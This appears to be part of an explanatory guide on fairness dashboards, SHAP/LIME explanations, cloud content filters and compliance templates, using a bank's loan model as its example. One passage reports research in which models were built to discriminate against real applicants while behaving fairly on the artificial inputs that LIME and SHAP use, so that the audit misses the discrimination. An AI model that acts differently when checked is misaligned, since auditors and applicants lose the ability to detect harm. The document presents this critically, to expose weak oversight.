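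In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the guideline into a formula. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen point out that this defined the offence by a figure that agencies would "generally" regard as evidence, and extended a rule about employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. The formula also compares a group's selection rate with the majority's, whereas the guidelines compare it with the highest rate of any group. If a lender approves 50 per cent of the majority, 45 per cent of one minority and 60 per cent of another, the first minority's ratio is 0.90 against the majority but 0.75 against the most successful group.

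The result also depends on which outcome counts as the positive one. A lender that approves 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women has a reassuring ratio of 0.92, but it refuses women five times as often as men. If the engineers had built the model to predict refusals, the same decisions would have produced an alarming ratio.

Watkins and Chen looked at seven fairness toolkits, with popularity figures from February 2022. Six suggested an 80 per cent threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used a band equivalent to 0.8 to 1.25 in a tutorial on medical spending, which has nothing to do with hiring. Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, applied the same band to other measures, such as false positive rates, and its users were told that a model within the band would pass the audit. The documentation of Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring-software firm pymetrics, described the four-fifths rule as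 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which contradicts the agencies' explanation.

Fairlearn was the exception, with no suggested threshold and a warning about applying methods from one setting in another. This matters for the claim that cloud vendors set the criterion, because Microsoft, which created Fairlearn, was the only one of the three big cloud vendors in the survey. The paper's headline figure of at least 600,000 downloads includes about 392,000 for Fairlearn, leaving roughly 284,000 for the three open-source toolkits that did suggest 80 per cent. Downloads also include repeat installations, so they are a poor measure of how many people used the threshold.

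Leaving a threshold out of a toolkit didn't always stop people from using one, though. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and used the 80 per cent threshold from AI Fairness 360.

In an American court, passing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for an employer to win. The plaintiff must choose the right comparison population, show a disparity with a suitable statistical test, and connect it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business necessity, and the outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which the court held that technically satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence, because other statistical tests had shown a disparity.

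The worked example shows why courts prefer tests of statistical significance. With 200 applicants in each group, approval rates of 50 and 41 per cent could differ this much by chance about 7 times in 100, so the evidence of a real disparity is fairly weak. With 2,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, chance would be a very implausible explanation, but the ratio of the two rates would still be 0.82. However, a significance test of overall approval rates misses the gap between 80 and 50 per cent among qualified applicants, which is far too large to attribute to chance even with only 100 people in each group.

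For the European bank the rule has no legal standing at all. It comes from American employment law, and even the main American fair-lending regulations don't mention it. (New York City's law on bias audits makes some employers publish a similar ratio, but it sets no pass mark.)

The rule is now losing its official basis. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. In July the US Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on the guidelines, effective January 2027. The EEOC later sent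 the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that employers can still face disparate impact liability because the opinion lacks the force of law. If the EEOC goes ahead with rescinding its guideline, the 0.8 threshold won't automatically disappear from code libraries, and a bank's data scientist could still download a tutorial that treats it as the mark of a fair model.

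### How SHAP and LIME explain a score

Fairness measures describe groups, but a loan officer may also need to know why the model rejected a particular applicant. For this, dashboards use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a score. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts with one applicant and generates many slightly altered copies, some with a higher income or a shorter employment history, for example. It runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. It presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

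SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant scores 50 and this applicant scores 70. Her estimated score would be 60 using only her income and 54 using only her debts. Income adds 10 points if it is considered first and 16 if it is considered after debt, for an average of 13. Debt adds 4 or 10, for an average of 7. Together they account for the 20 points by which her score exceeds the average.

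The neat arithmetic makes the explanation look more certain than it is. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations for the same refusal. Common versions of both LIME and SHAP also feed the model combinations that no real applicant has, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's output for these cases affects the explanation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases, so that LIME and SHAP could miss the discrimination.

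A model can also discriminate without any such trick. If the bank's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, the chart will attribute nothing to ethnicity, even in a city where postcode predicts ethnicity well. Attribution also describes only the model. A large contribution from income shows that the model relies on income, but not that a pay rise would make this person more likely to repay.

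These faults are often tolerable for debugging. AWS's *Model Explainability* presents Clarify's explanations as a way to help modellers, developers and other internal stakeholders understand a model or debug its predictions. A data scientist who finds that the loan model relies heavily on account numbers has found a mistake, even if the exact percentage is off. But an auditor who wants proof that ethnicity played no part needs much more evidence than the same chart provides. The method, SHAP, will outlast Clarify, since AWS lists it among the product's replacements.

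### Official guidance that includes these measures

Governments and international organisations also pass these measures on. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed AI governance tools from such bodies on several continents, ranging from questionnaires to software. It found that more than 38 per cent of the tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the report identifies the three as SHAP, LIME and coded versions of the four-fifths rule.

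Kaye and Dixon's 38 per cent figure comes from a limited sample of tools and includes mere mentions of faulty measures, so it does not show that 38 per cent of official guidance recommends them. One example, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, was a 2021 paper from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog that referred only briefly to SHAP and LIME.

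Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 items with such measures in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the number at 15. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns but said the organisation couldn't vet every tool it listed. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a compliance officer who finds a tool there may well take the listing as approval. This gives the tool's formula a kind of official backing without any vendor having to promote it, even if no official has checked whether it suits the case.

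### Who the toolkits expect to do the work

Older research on toolkits found a similar narrowing in the work they ask people to do. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill searched for AI ethics toolkits in May and June 2021, as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates. They chose 27 for close reading, with variety in mind rather than statistical representativeness. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. (Madaio worked at Microsoft Research, and the sample included several Microsoft toolkits.)

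The toolkits mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners. Many fitted into the software data scientists already used to build models, and some assumed these users had the power to change important design decisions. Several also stressed that fairness was a social matter and told teams to consult the people a system might harm. But they gave little help with finding those people, and none fully specified how to consult them. One Microsoft guide advised teams to bring in a "neutral" researcher so that everyone would be heard, but didn't explain what would make a researcher neutral. A data scientist could follow such a toolkit conscientiously and still not know what to do if her manager ignored the results.

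The sample dates from before ChatGPT, so it can't describe today's products. A later review, using a different method, suggests the overall pattern lasted. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by intended user and stage of work. The great majority served designers and developers handling data or building and testing models. Far fewer helped organisational leaders or people affected by a system.

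Only 36.3 per cent of the tools came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, and Kuehnert and colleagues counted even hypothetical case studies as evidence. The fairness formulas are correct as arithmetic, but without more testing it is unclear whether a team that uses them builds a fairer system.

### What the data can't show

Kuehnert and colleagues found few tools for the earliest stage of a project, when an organisation asks whether AI would improve on what it already does. A dashboard can't fill that gap, because it needs a finished model to measure. Suppose a bank scored applicants by the contacts in their phones. The model might do perfectly on every fairness measure, and customers might still object that a lender shouldn't be looking at their contacts. Their objection would be to the bank's decision to build the system, which the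 dashboard doesn't record.

Problems with labels are less obvious. A model that reproduced its labels exactly would have an equal opportunity difference and an equalized odds difference of zero, whatever was wrong with the labels. If loan officers had marked good applicants from group B as bad risks, a model that copied them would still score zero on both metrics. Accurate labels can mislead too. Suppose the bank charged group B higher interest for years, and more of its members defaulted as a result. The record of defaults would be correct, but the bank's own rates would have caused some of them, and the model would treat them all as evidence about the borrowers. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, so someone has to find out how the bank produced the labels.

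The dashboard also measures the model's recommendations, which may differ from the bank's final decisions. In the worked example, the model recommends refusing 100 people in group A and 118 in group B. Suppose loan officers review these cases and approve 20 of the applicants from group A, perhaps because they know how to argue their case, but none from group B. The approval rate rises to 60 per cent in A and stays at 41 per cent in B. The ratio for the bank's final decisions is then 0.68, while the scorecard in the compliance file still shows 0.82.

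## What content filters check

Content filters score each message while the system is running. This lets them check the bank chatbot's answers to questions about loans and the letters it drafts to tell applicants the outcome, which a fairness dashboard can't do.

### The path of one message

Suppose a bank customer types, "My ex-husband ruined my credit and I could kill him. Can I still get a loan?" On Azure, classifiers first rate the message safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. This message might sensibly be rated low for violence and safe for the rest. Azure blocks content rated medium or above by default, so the message would go on to the language model. If it had been rated medium for violence, the bank's application would have received an error, and the customer would have had no answer about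 her loan.

The language model's answer then goes through the same classifiers. If one of them rates it medium or above, the application normally receives no text, only a code showing that the filter stopped it. Some chatbots display an answer while the model is still generating it, so the customer may have read part of it before the filter stops the rest. Microsoft estimates that each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

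Azure can also return a record of each check, with the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked anything. For the message about the ex-husband, the violence entry would be "low" and "filtered: false". The bank can store these records as a log.

Amazon's and Google's products work in nearly the same order. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock runs all the checks on a customer's message at once and replaces a blocked answer with a message the bank wrote in advance. Model Armor returns a verdict, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the application that called it is responsible for blocking. If the bank's developers forgot to act on the verdict, the filter would still run but block nothing.

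Model Armor also scores each message without the rest of the conversation, and Azure's standard checks on user input cover only the latest message.

### Categories, levels and defaults

The three products have different categories, and their thresholds don't mean the same thing. (All three can also look for attempts to trick the model.)

| | Azure | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
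| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, sexually suggestive, dangerous content, violence, child sexual abuse material |
| What the level measures | How severe the content is | How confident the classifier is that it is harmful | How confident the classifier is that it is harmful |
| Usual starting point | Medium | Medium, once the customer has created a guardrail | Customer chooses |
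| Effect of "High" | Blocks least | Blocks most | Blocks least |
| Personal data | Optional, in preview | Optional, blocks or masks it | Optional, blocks or redacts it |
| Known copyrighted text | On by default | No dedicated filter | No dedicated filter |
| Support in source documents | Optional, in preview | Optional | No dedicated filter |

On Bedrock, a High setting blocks content even when the classifier has only low confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. On Azure, High blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about this, describing High both as flagging "only the most severe content" and as "Most restrictive". In the setup instructions, Microsoft tells customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which would block less. A compliance officer who finds "High"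 in a report therefore needs to know which vendor's setting it refers to.

Severity can also be low when confidence is high, and the reverse. A classifier may be certain that a mild insult is an insult but unsure whether an oddly worded sentence is a death threat. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, had to put the products' outputs on a common scale before comparing them, because Azure returned whole numbers from 0 to 7 and Model Armor returned whole numbers from 0 to 3. Rescaling puts the numbers in the same range, but a severity score of 3 still doesn't mean the same thing as a confidence score of 3.

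Microsoft publishes a sample sentence for each severity level. Its example of medium hate is "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers", which the default threshold would block. The low level includes stereotypes and prejudiced opinions, which the threshold lets through. A message that describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is also rated low and reaches the chatbot. That is probably right, because a customer in debt who writes such a message needs a reply more than an error code. But the filter only lets the message through, and the bank still has to make sure the reply is good.

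Some defaults are also harder to avoid than others. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch off the four main Azure categories. Bedrock applies no guardrail until the customer creates one and refers to it when calling the model. AWS's console starts at the usual medium setting, according to Turbot's *Policy*, a page from a company that sells cloud-management software. Google advises Model Armor customers to start at High for hate speech and harassment, but a sample command in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* sets both to medium and above, so a developer who copies it will block more than Google advises.

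Google's Gemini models have a separate set of built-in filters. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the adjustable ones as off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, although filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data stay on. Google's *Safety settings* attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety", meaning that Google expects the model to avoid harmful answers without the filters. This is a reasonable design choice, but it shows that vendors disagree on whether a responsible system needs a hate speech filter switched on.

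Some of the extras would be more useful to a bank than the harm categories. A groundedness check compares an answer with the documents it should rest on. If the chatbot quotes an early-repayment fee of 1 per cent and the bank's price list has 2 per cent, this check could catch the error. On Azure it was off by default in Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, and it is still in preview. The filter for known song lyrics and recipes, which a loan chatbot will seldom need, was on. (Some customers also need the corresponding filter for computer code to keep Microsoft's copyright protection.)

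Personal-data filters need local settings too. Model Armor's basic version detects six kinds of data, including US social security and taxpayer numbers. A Polish bank needs the advanced version to catch Polish identity numbers. Language is another problem for the bank, because Microsoft trained and tested its four main text classifiers on eight languages that don't include Polish. Microsoft says the service can work in other languages but that "the quality might vary", and it tells customers to do their own testing.

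### What a threshold trades off

Suppose a large service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it stops 900 harmful messages, misses 100 and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. The share of its flags that are right is

900 / (900 + 9,990) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent.

Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so most of the messages the filter flags are harmless, even though its error rates are fairly low. The table adds two other thresholds for the same filter, with invented but plausible error rates.

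| Threshold | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict (catches 97%, wrongly flags 3%) | 970 | 30 | 29,970 | 3% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops 70 more harmful messages and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 285 harmless messages for each additional harmful one. This could be justified if a harmful message might lead to a death and a blocked customer only has to rephrase a question, but it would not be justified for mild insults. Human reviewers could check the flagged messages, but at one minute each, the middle threshold's 10,890 flags would take about 180 hours of work a day.

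Overall accuracy hides all of this. The middle threshold gives the right result for 99.0 per cent of messages, but switching the filter off would give the right result for 99.9 per cent, since only one message in a thousand is harmful. Benchmarks can also mislead, because many contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. On 1,000 of each, the middle threshold would produce 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 8 per cent in the live service.

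Google acknowledges that stricter filter settings raise the risk of false alarms. It rates that risk as "very low" at Model Armor's High threshold, "moderate" at medium and above, and "high" at low and above, and it recommends against using low and above for general content. For example, one of Google's code samples for Gemini sets the filters to their strictest level and asks the model for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the filter blocks the answer as harassment.

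Medium settings can also block legitimate input. In December 2025 an Azure customer complained that its bots couldn't process valid customer information, and a moderator on Microsoft's support forum attributed this to the default filters. This is a single case, diagnosed from a forum post, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Independent tests of accuracy

The vendors' setup guides describe accuracy mostly in words. Google's High threshold flags content only when there is "near-certainty of a violation". AWS explains that a stronger filter is more likely to catch harmful content, but doesn't give the probability at any strength. Microsoft's page of default settings has no error rates either. A bank that wants to fill in the table above for its own chatbot has to measure the rates itself or look for outside tests.

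The largest such test, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), covered older products. Between March and August 2024, it sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. It used four collections of labelled text, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

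| Test collection | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long comments, open hate) | 7.5% / 8.1% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| SBIC (real posts, implied hate) | 12.9% / 25.1% | 32% / 42% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| ToxiGen (AI-generated, implied hate) | 7.2% / 51.9% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

Amazon's service detected open hate well but missed about half of the ToxiGen sentences, which insult groups without using slurs. Google's service caught almost all open hate, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments in the same collection.

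The errors fell unevenly across groups. In one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. Most services let through much of the hate speech about disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the identity words in sentences, for example by replacing a majority group with a minority one. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service, while words for Latino people often lowered it.

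To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a score and then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences that contained an identity word made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's false alarms. Every service also flagged some replies that argued against hate speech. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass.

Hartmann and colleagues had to rely on other people's labels. When they read the false alarms themselves, they judged between 2 and 13 per cent of them, depending on the service, to be hateful. Mislabelling on that scale is far too small to explain Google's false-alarm rates. A bank whose filter produced such false alarms might block a Muslim customer's question about an interest-free mortgage, and the log would record it as a correct block.

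Some of the misses were due more to the threshold than to the classifier. Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ToxiGen sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. But it gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues therefore asked vendors for better guidance on setting thresholds.

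A newer test covers two of the current products and comes closer to a bank's concerns. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, collected more than 150 policy documents, including the EU AI Act, financial regulators' guidance and companies' codes of conduct. They had language models write messages that broke specific rules in these documents, along with similar messages that complied. They then tested 19 filters. These are the shares of rule-breaking messages that three of them caught:

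| Source of the rules | Azure Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1.3% | 27.1% | 79.3% |
| Finance | 0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 74.3% |

Azure probably scored zero on finance because it has no category for insider trading or money laundering, not because it malfunctioned. Much of Bedrock's lead may come from its "misconduct" category, which covers requests for help with crime or fraud, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The filters' results on Instagram's rules fit this explanation. On a 0-to-1 measure that combines catches and false alarms, the 19 filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech, which nearly every vendor covers, and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

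Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, and the messages are synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real customers. But the gap between 0 and 86 per cent on finance is too wide for the choice of test messages to explain easily. In the two domains where Kang and colleagues tested both, most filters did better on whole conversations than on single messages, which is a reason to worry about products that check messages one at a time.

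*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar tension among openly available models. Four dedicated filter models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent. One general-purpose model failed to flag the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Cloud customers don't get Llama Guard or ShieldGemma by default, so these rates can't be applied to Azure's filter or Model Armor. They do suggest that filters still had trouble catching politely worded prejudice in 2026.

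### What "filter on" proves

Despite these error rates, a filter is attractive as proof of responsible AI because an auditor can see its setting and a log of its activity. Checking the error rates would take a labelled sample of the bank's own messages. Software can also check the setting without an auditor. An automated rule from the security company Trend Micro requires Bedrock guardrails to be set to at least medium strength in five harm categories, for both inputs and outputs, and classes a failure as high risk.

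Turbot's software can also enforce a guardrail's settings across a company's cloud accounts. Unless the company chooses its own values, the software enforces the defaults from AWS's console. AWS probably chose medium as a sensible default for new customers. If a company switches on enforcement and changes nothing else, medium becomes the rule for every team, although nobody there has asked how many messages it misses.

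The setting doesn't even show that the filter blocks harmful content. All three vendors offer a mode that detects such content without blocking it, so a log full of detections may come from a filter that blocked none of them. Google recommends this mode for testing and mentions compliance audits as another use. A Bedrock guardrail needs only one filter, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, so a bank could satisfy a checklist item that asks for "a guardrail" with one that only blocks the names of its competitors.

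The setting also does not show that every message went through the filter. A developer can attach a different Azure configuration to a single request, overriding the one an auditor sees on the deployment. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the bank's software has to look for, and the setting still reads "on". Microsoft had to choose between returning an unfiltered answer and returning none, and many customers would prefer the unfiltered answer. AWS also updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so last year's test results may describe a different classifier. An auditor can answer some of these questions from logs, but Model Armor and Bedrock keep the content of blocked messages only if the customer has switched logging on.

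A filter's performance matters directly under the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. A provider that relies on a filter as its safeguard would need evidence of how many such images get through, and it can't get that evidence from the filter's setting.

Even a perfect filter would prove very little about compliance with lending law. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin, which is unlawful, and the chatbot drafts this letter: "Thank you for your application. After careful review, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time." The filter would pass the letter because it contains no hate, insults, sexual content, violence or help with a crime. A groundedness check would pass it too, because the letter accurately reports the bank's decision, which is the source document.

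The loan model in the earlier fairness example refused 50 qualified applicants in group B and 20 in group A. A filter would pass all 70 of their letters because it checks one letter at a time, and the disparity appears only when someone compares the two groups.

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks come closest to a legal test. The bank writes its own rules in ordinary language, and the software checks whether each answer follows them. For example, a rule could require every refusal letter to state a reason. But the bank would first have to work out what the law requires, and a letter could satisfy the rule by giving a reason that wasn't the real one.

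## How compliance templates turn rules into checklists

A compliance template takes over part of the work of deciding what the law requires, because the vendor has already read the regulation, divided it into controls and written tasks for the customer. Microsoft's *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager* describes ready-made templates in Purview for more than 360 regulations. Four of them concern AI: the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk. Microsoft sells all four as premium templates, so each one uses up part of the customer's licence.

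Lemieux (2024), of Microsoft, announced the AI templates in *Empowering compliance in a complex regulatory landscape with Microsoft Purview Compliance Manager* in November 2024, nearly two years before the Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act. Lemieux said the templates would guide organisations through the Act's requirements, identify gaps and recommend corrections.

### One duty, from article to evidence

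Record-keeping is a useful example of how the software handles a legal duty because it is one of the easiest duties to automate. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. If a customer complains in June that the bank refused her a loan in January, these records might show which version of the scoring model the bank used and what score it gave her.

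The bank's compliance officer first creates an assessment, which applies one template to chosen services, such as Microsoft 365 or Azure. The software then lists the controls for the AI Act. Rencore, which sells a companion product, gives "keeping records of AI activity" as an example of a control in its walk-through, *Managing and monitoring your EU AI Act compliance with Compliance Manager*.

Each control comes with improvement actions, Microsoft's name for the tasks that satisfy it. An obvious one here would be recording what people ask the bank's AI apps and what the apps answer. Microsoft documents how to do this for apps on Foundry, its platform for building AI apps and agents (AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions). An administrator turns on the connection to Purview, which captures the prompts and responses, then creates a retention policy that sets how long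 to keep them. Another action might be to write a policy on who reads the logs, which nobody can do by changing a setting.

Then the bank needs evidence that it has done these things. Compliance Manager can test some technical actions automatically. According to Microsoft, these tests come mainly from built-in checks, Microsoft Secure Score and Microsoft Defender for Cloud. For the written policy, an employee uploads a file and records a test result. Texas A&M's guide to the software, *Compliance Manager*, lists policy documents, configuration screenshots, audit reports and training records as evidence to upload. The bank can also give an outside auditor an account with permission to view the assessment and edit its test data.

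A control passes if all its actions have passed, or if at least one has passed and the rest are out of scope. So if the bank retains its logs and someone marks the policy on reading them as out of scope, the record-keeping control passes. A template written for thousands of organisations needs this option, but an auditor has to open the control to see that someone used it.

A control can also show a pass based on evidence from the wrong system. The bank's high-risk system is its loan-scoring model, which has no prompts or responses for Purview to capture. The captured records would come from the customer chatbot, which probably isn't a high-risk system. The record-keeping control could therefore show a pass even if the scoring model kept no records.

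This is possible because an assessment covers services, while the Act's duties apply to individual AI systems. This mismatch is Rencore's main criticism of Compliance Manager. Rencore adds that the software can't determine whether an agent is high-risk, because that depends on how people use the agent. It describes one customer that found more than 50 unsanctioned agents, 12 of them high-risk. Rencore sells software for finding such agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem, and it may not be using "high-risk" in the Act's sense. But customers do define an assessment by choosing services, according to Microsoft's own instructions.

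Microsoft plans to narrow the gap with a feature that would let customers map individual Foundry agents to regulations and see each agent's compliance status (Microsoft, 2025). In August 2026 the feature was still in development, and Microsoft had postponed its general release from August to October. It would help with the bank's agents on Foundry but not with a model that a department had bought elsewhere and never registered.

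For systems on Foundry, the evidence can already be more informative than a log. *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down* (Sameki, 2025) describes how developers can test an app for bias, invented answers and safety, then tag the evidence to a regulatory control so that compliance staff see both in one place. According to Microsoft, developers can also export a PDF report on a project with the model's version, content filter settings and test results. This is much better evidence than a policy document because it describes a particular system. But the tag only links a result to a control, so a test in which the chatbot gave unsupported answers to 8 per cent of questions would fit under an accuracy control just as well as a test with a rate of 1 per cent, unless the bank had decided what rate was acceptable.

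Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation* describes the assessments and Foundry's deployment reports as what compliance teams need "to satisfy audit requirements", answer regulators' questions and keep a trail of evidence. It says that after a breach, an organisation needs to show that it had a compliance framework in place. It also says that end users "are not affected" by the work, meaning that it won't disrupt them. Loan applicants are also unaffected, because filling in an assessment doesn't by itself change any lending decision.

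### How the points add up

Compliance Manager turns the completed actions into a score. Microsoft gives each action a fixed number of points, depending on what kind of safeguard it is:

| | Mandatory (nobody can bypass it) | Discretionary (people have to follow a policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative | 27 | 9 |
| Detective | 3 | 1 |
| Corrective | 3 | 1 |

The weights make sense for information security, where Microsoft's examples come from. Automatically rejecting weak passwords is more reliable than sending staff a memo about choosing strong ones, and preventing a breach is better than discovering it afterwards.

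Compliance templates suit the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act much less well than they suit technical settings. In lending, oversight depends on a loan officer who thinks about the AI's credit scores and sometimes disagrees with them. Microsoft's definition makes this discretionary, so it can earn at most 9 points, while encrypting a database can earn 27. Suppose an assessment contained three mandatory preventative settings worth 27 points each and nine discretionary detective tasks, such as a monthly review of refused applications, worth 1 point each. A bank that switched on the settings and did none of the tasks would have 81 of 90 points, or 90 per cent.

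Rencore advises customers to start with the five failing controls worth the most points, calling this "the fastest route to a stronger score". The points reflect the type of safeguard rather than what matters most under the AI Act. A bank that followed this advice would probably get to its monthly reviews last.

Some of the points in the bank's score come from actions that Microsoft carries out itself as the cloud provider. Customers can also earn points by uploading a spreadsheet of compliance work they did in other systems, which Microsoft says lets them "quickly start increasing their overall compliance score". The spreadsheet is the customer's own account of that work, though the work may well be real.

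Averages can mislead too. For services that Defender for Cloud monitors, the software scores each cloud subscription and then averages those scores. If the bank had a test subscription whose only resource passed and a live one whose 99 resources all failed, the action would score 50 per cent.

### What software can check by itself

AWS's generative AI best practices framework, written with input from the consultancy Deloitte, has 72 automated controls and 38 manual ones. Audit Manager collects evidence for the automated controls from AWS services, but customers have to upload evidence for the manual ones themselves. The controls serve eight principles, and AWS gives an example of what the evidence could show for each principle. AWS's overview doesn't split the automated and manual controls by principle, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from its examples.

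| Principle | AWS's example | What software could confirm | What a person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Document the source and quality of new data | A document exists | Whether it is true and complete |
| Safe | Evaluate the model regularly against set measures | An evaluation ran | Whether the measures suit the use |
| Fair | Monitor for biased outcomes and send alerts | The monitor is on | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap to accept |
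| Sustainable | Identify existing models to reuse | Which models are in use | Whether an existing model would do |
| Resilience | Monitor for disruptions and send alerts | The alerts are on | Whether the response is adequate |
| Privacy | Set up notification of accidental disclosures | The notification is on | How serious a disclosure is |
| Accuracy | Detect errors and analyse their causes | How many errors a test found | What caused them |
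| Secure | Encrypt inputs and outputs | Encryption is on | Whether the protection fits the threat |

Security is the easiest of the eight to automate, because a setting such as encryption is itself the safeguard. For fairness, the setting shows only that some monitor is running. The check would pass even if the bank were monitoring differences between men and women but not between ethnic groups.

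Customers often have to collect direct evidence of how a model behaves manually. AWS suggests that they write test prompts, send them to the model and upload the responses. In one sample prompt, the user asks whether the model has been to a certain place and then makes a remark about the race or religion of the people there. The bank has to fill in the remark and decide whether the answer is acceptable. AWS also offers a sample script that automates the process. As written, the script sends "Hello" and reports success once the model has replied, without examining the reply. AWS intends customers to extend the script, but a bank that ran it regularly without changes would collect evidence only that its model responds to "Hello".

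Even automatically collected evidence can have gaps, depending on the region. AWS warns that the operation it uses to list a customer's custom models works in only two US regions, so a bank that runs its custom models in Frankfurt may see no evidence about them. An auditor who didn't know this might conclude that the bank had no custom models.

Suppose now that the bank's chatbot passes all 72 automated controls and that nobody has started on the 38 manual ones. If a manager reported the share of controls completed, it would be

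72 / 110 = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

The bank would appear to be 65 per cent compliant, with no human judgement on record. A second bank that had passed 50 automated controls and completed 22 manual ones would get the same score, although it had thought much harder about its chatbot and left more of its settings wrong.

Microsoft's weights would separate the two banks, but in favour of the one that recorded no judgement. If each automated control earned 27 points and each manual one earned 9, as preventative actions do in Compliance Manager, the first bank would score 85 per cent and the second 68 per cent. (Amazon's Audit Manager doesn't calculate such a score. Its dashboard shows which controls have evidence of non-compliance, which is more useful and harder to put on a slide.)

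Google's framework focuses even more on what software can confirm. Khurana and Bhangale describe a list based on the NIST framework and on a profile from the Cyber Risk Institute, which writes security controls for financial firms. In Google's Audit Manager, the customer selects the framework and the projects to examine. The software collects evidence from Google's AI platform, storage and access management. The report for external auditors gives each control's status and links to the evidence.

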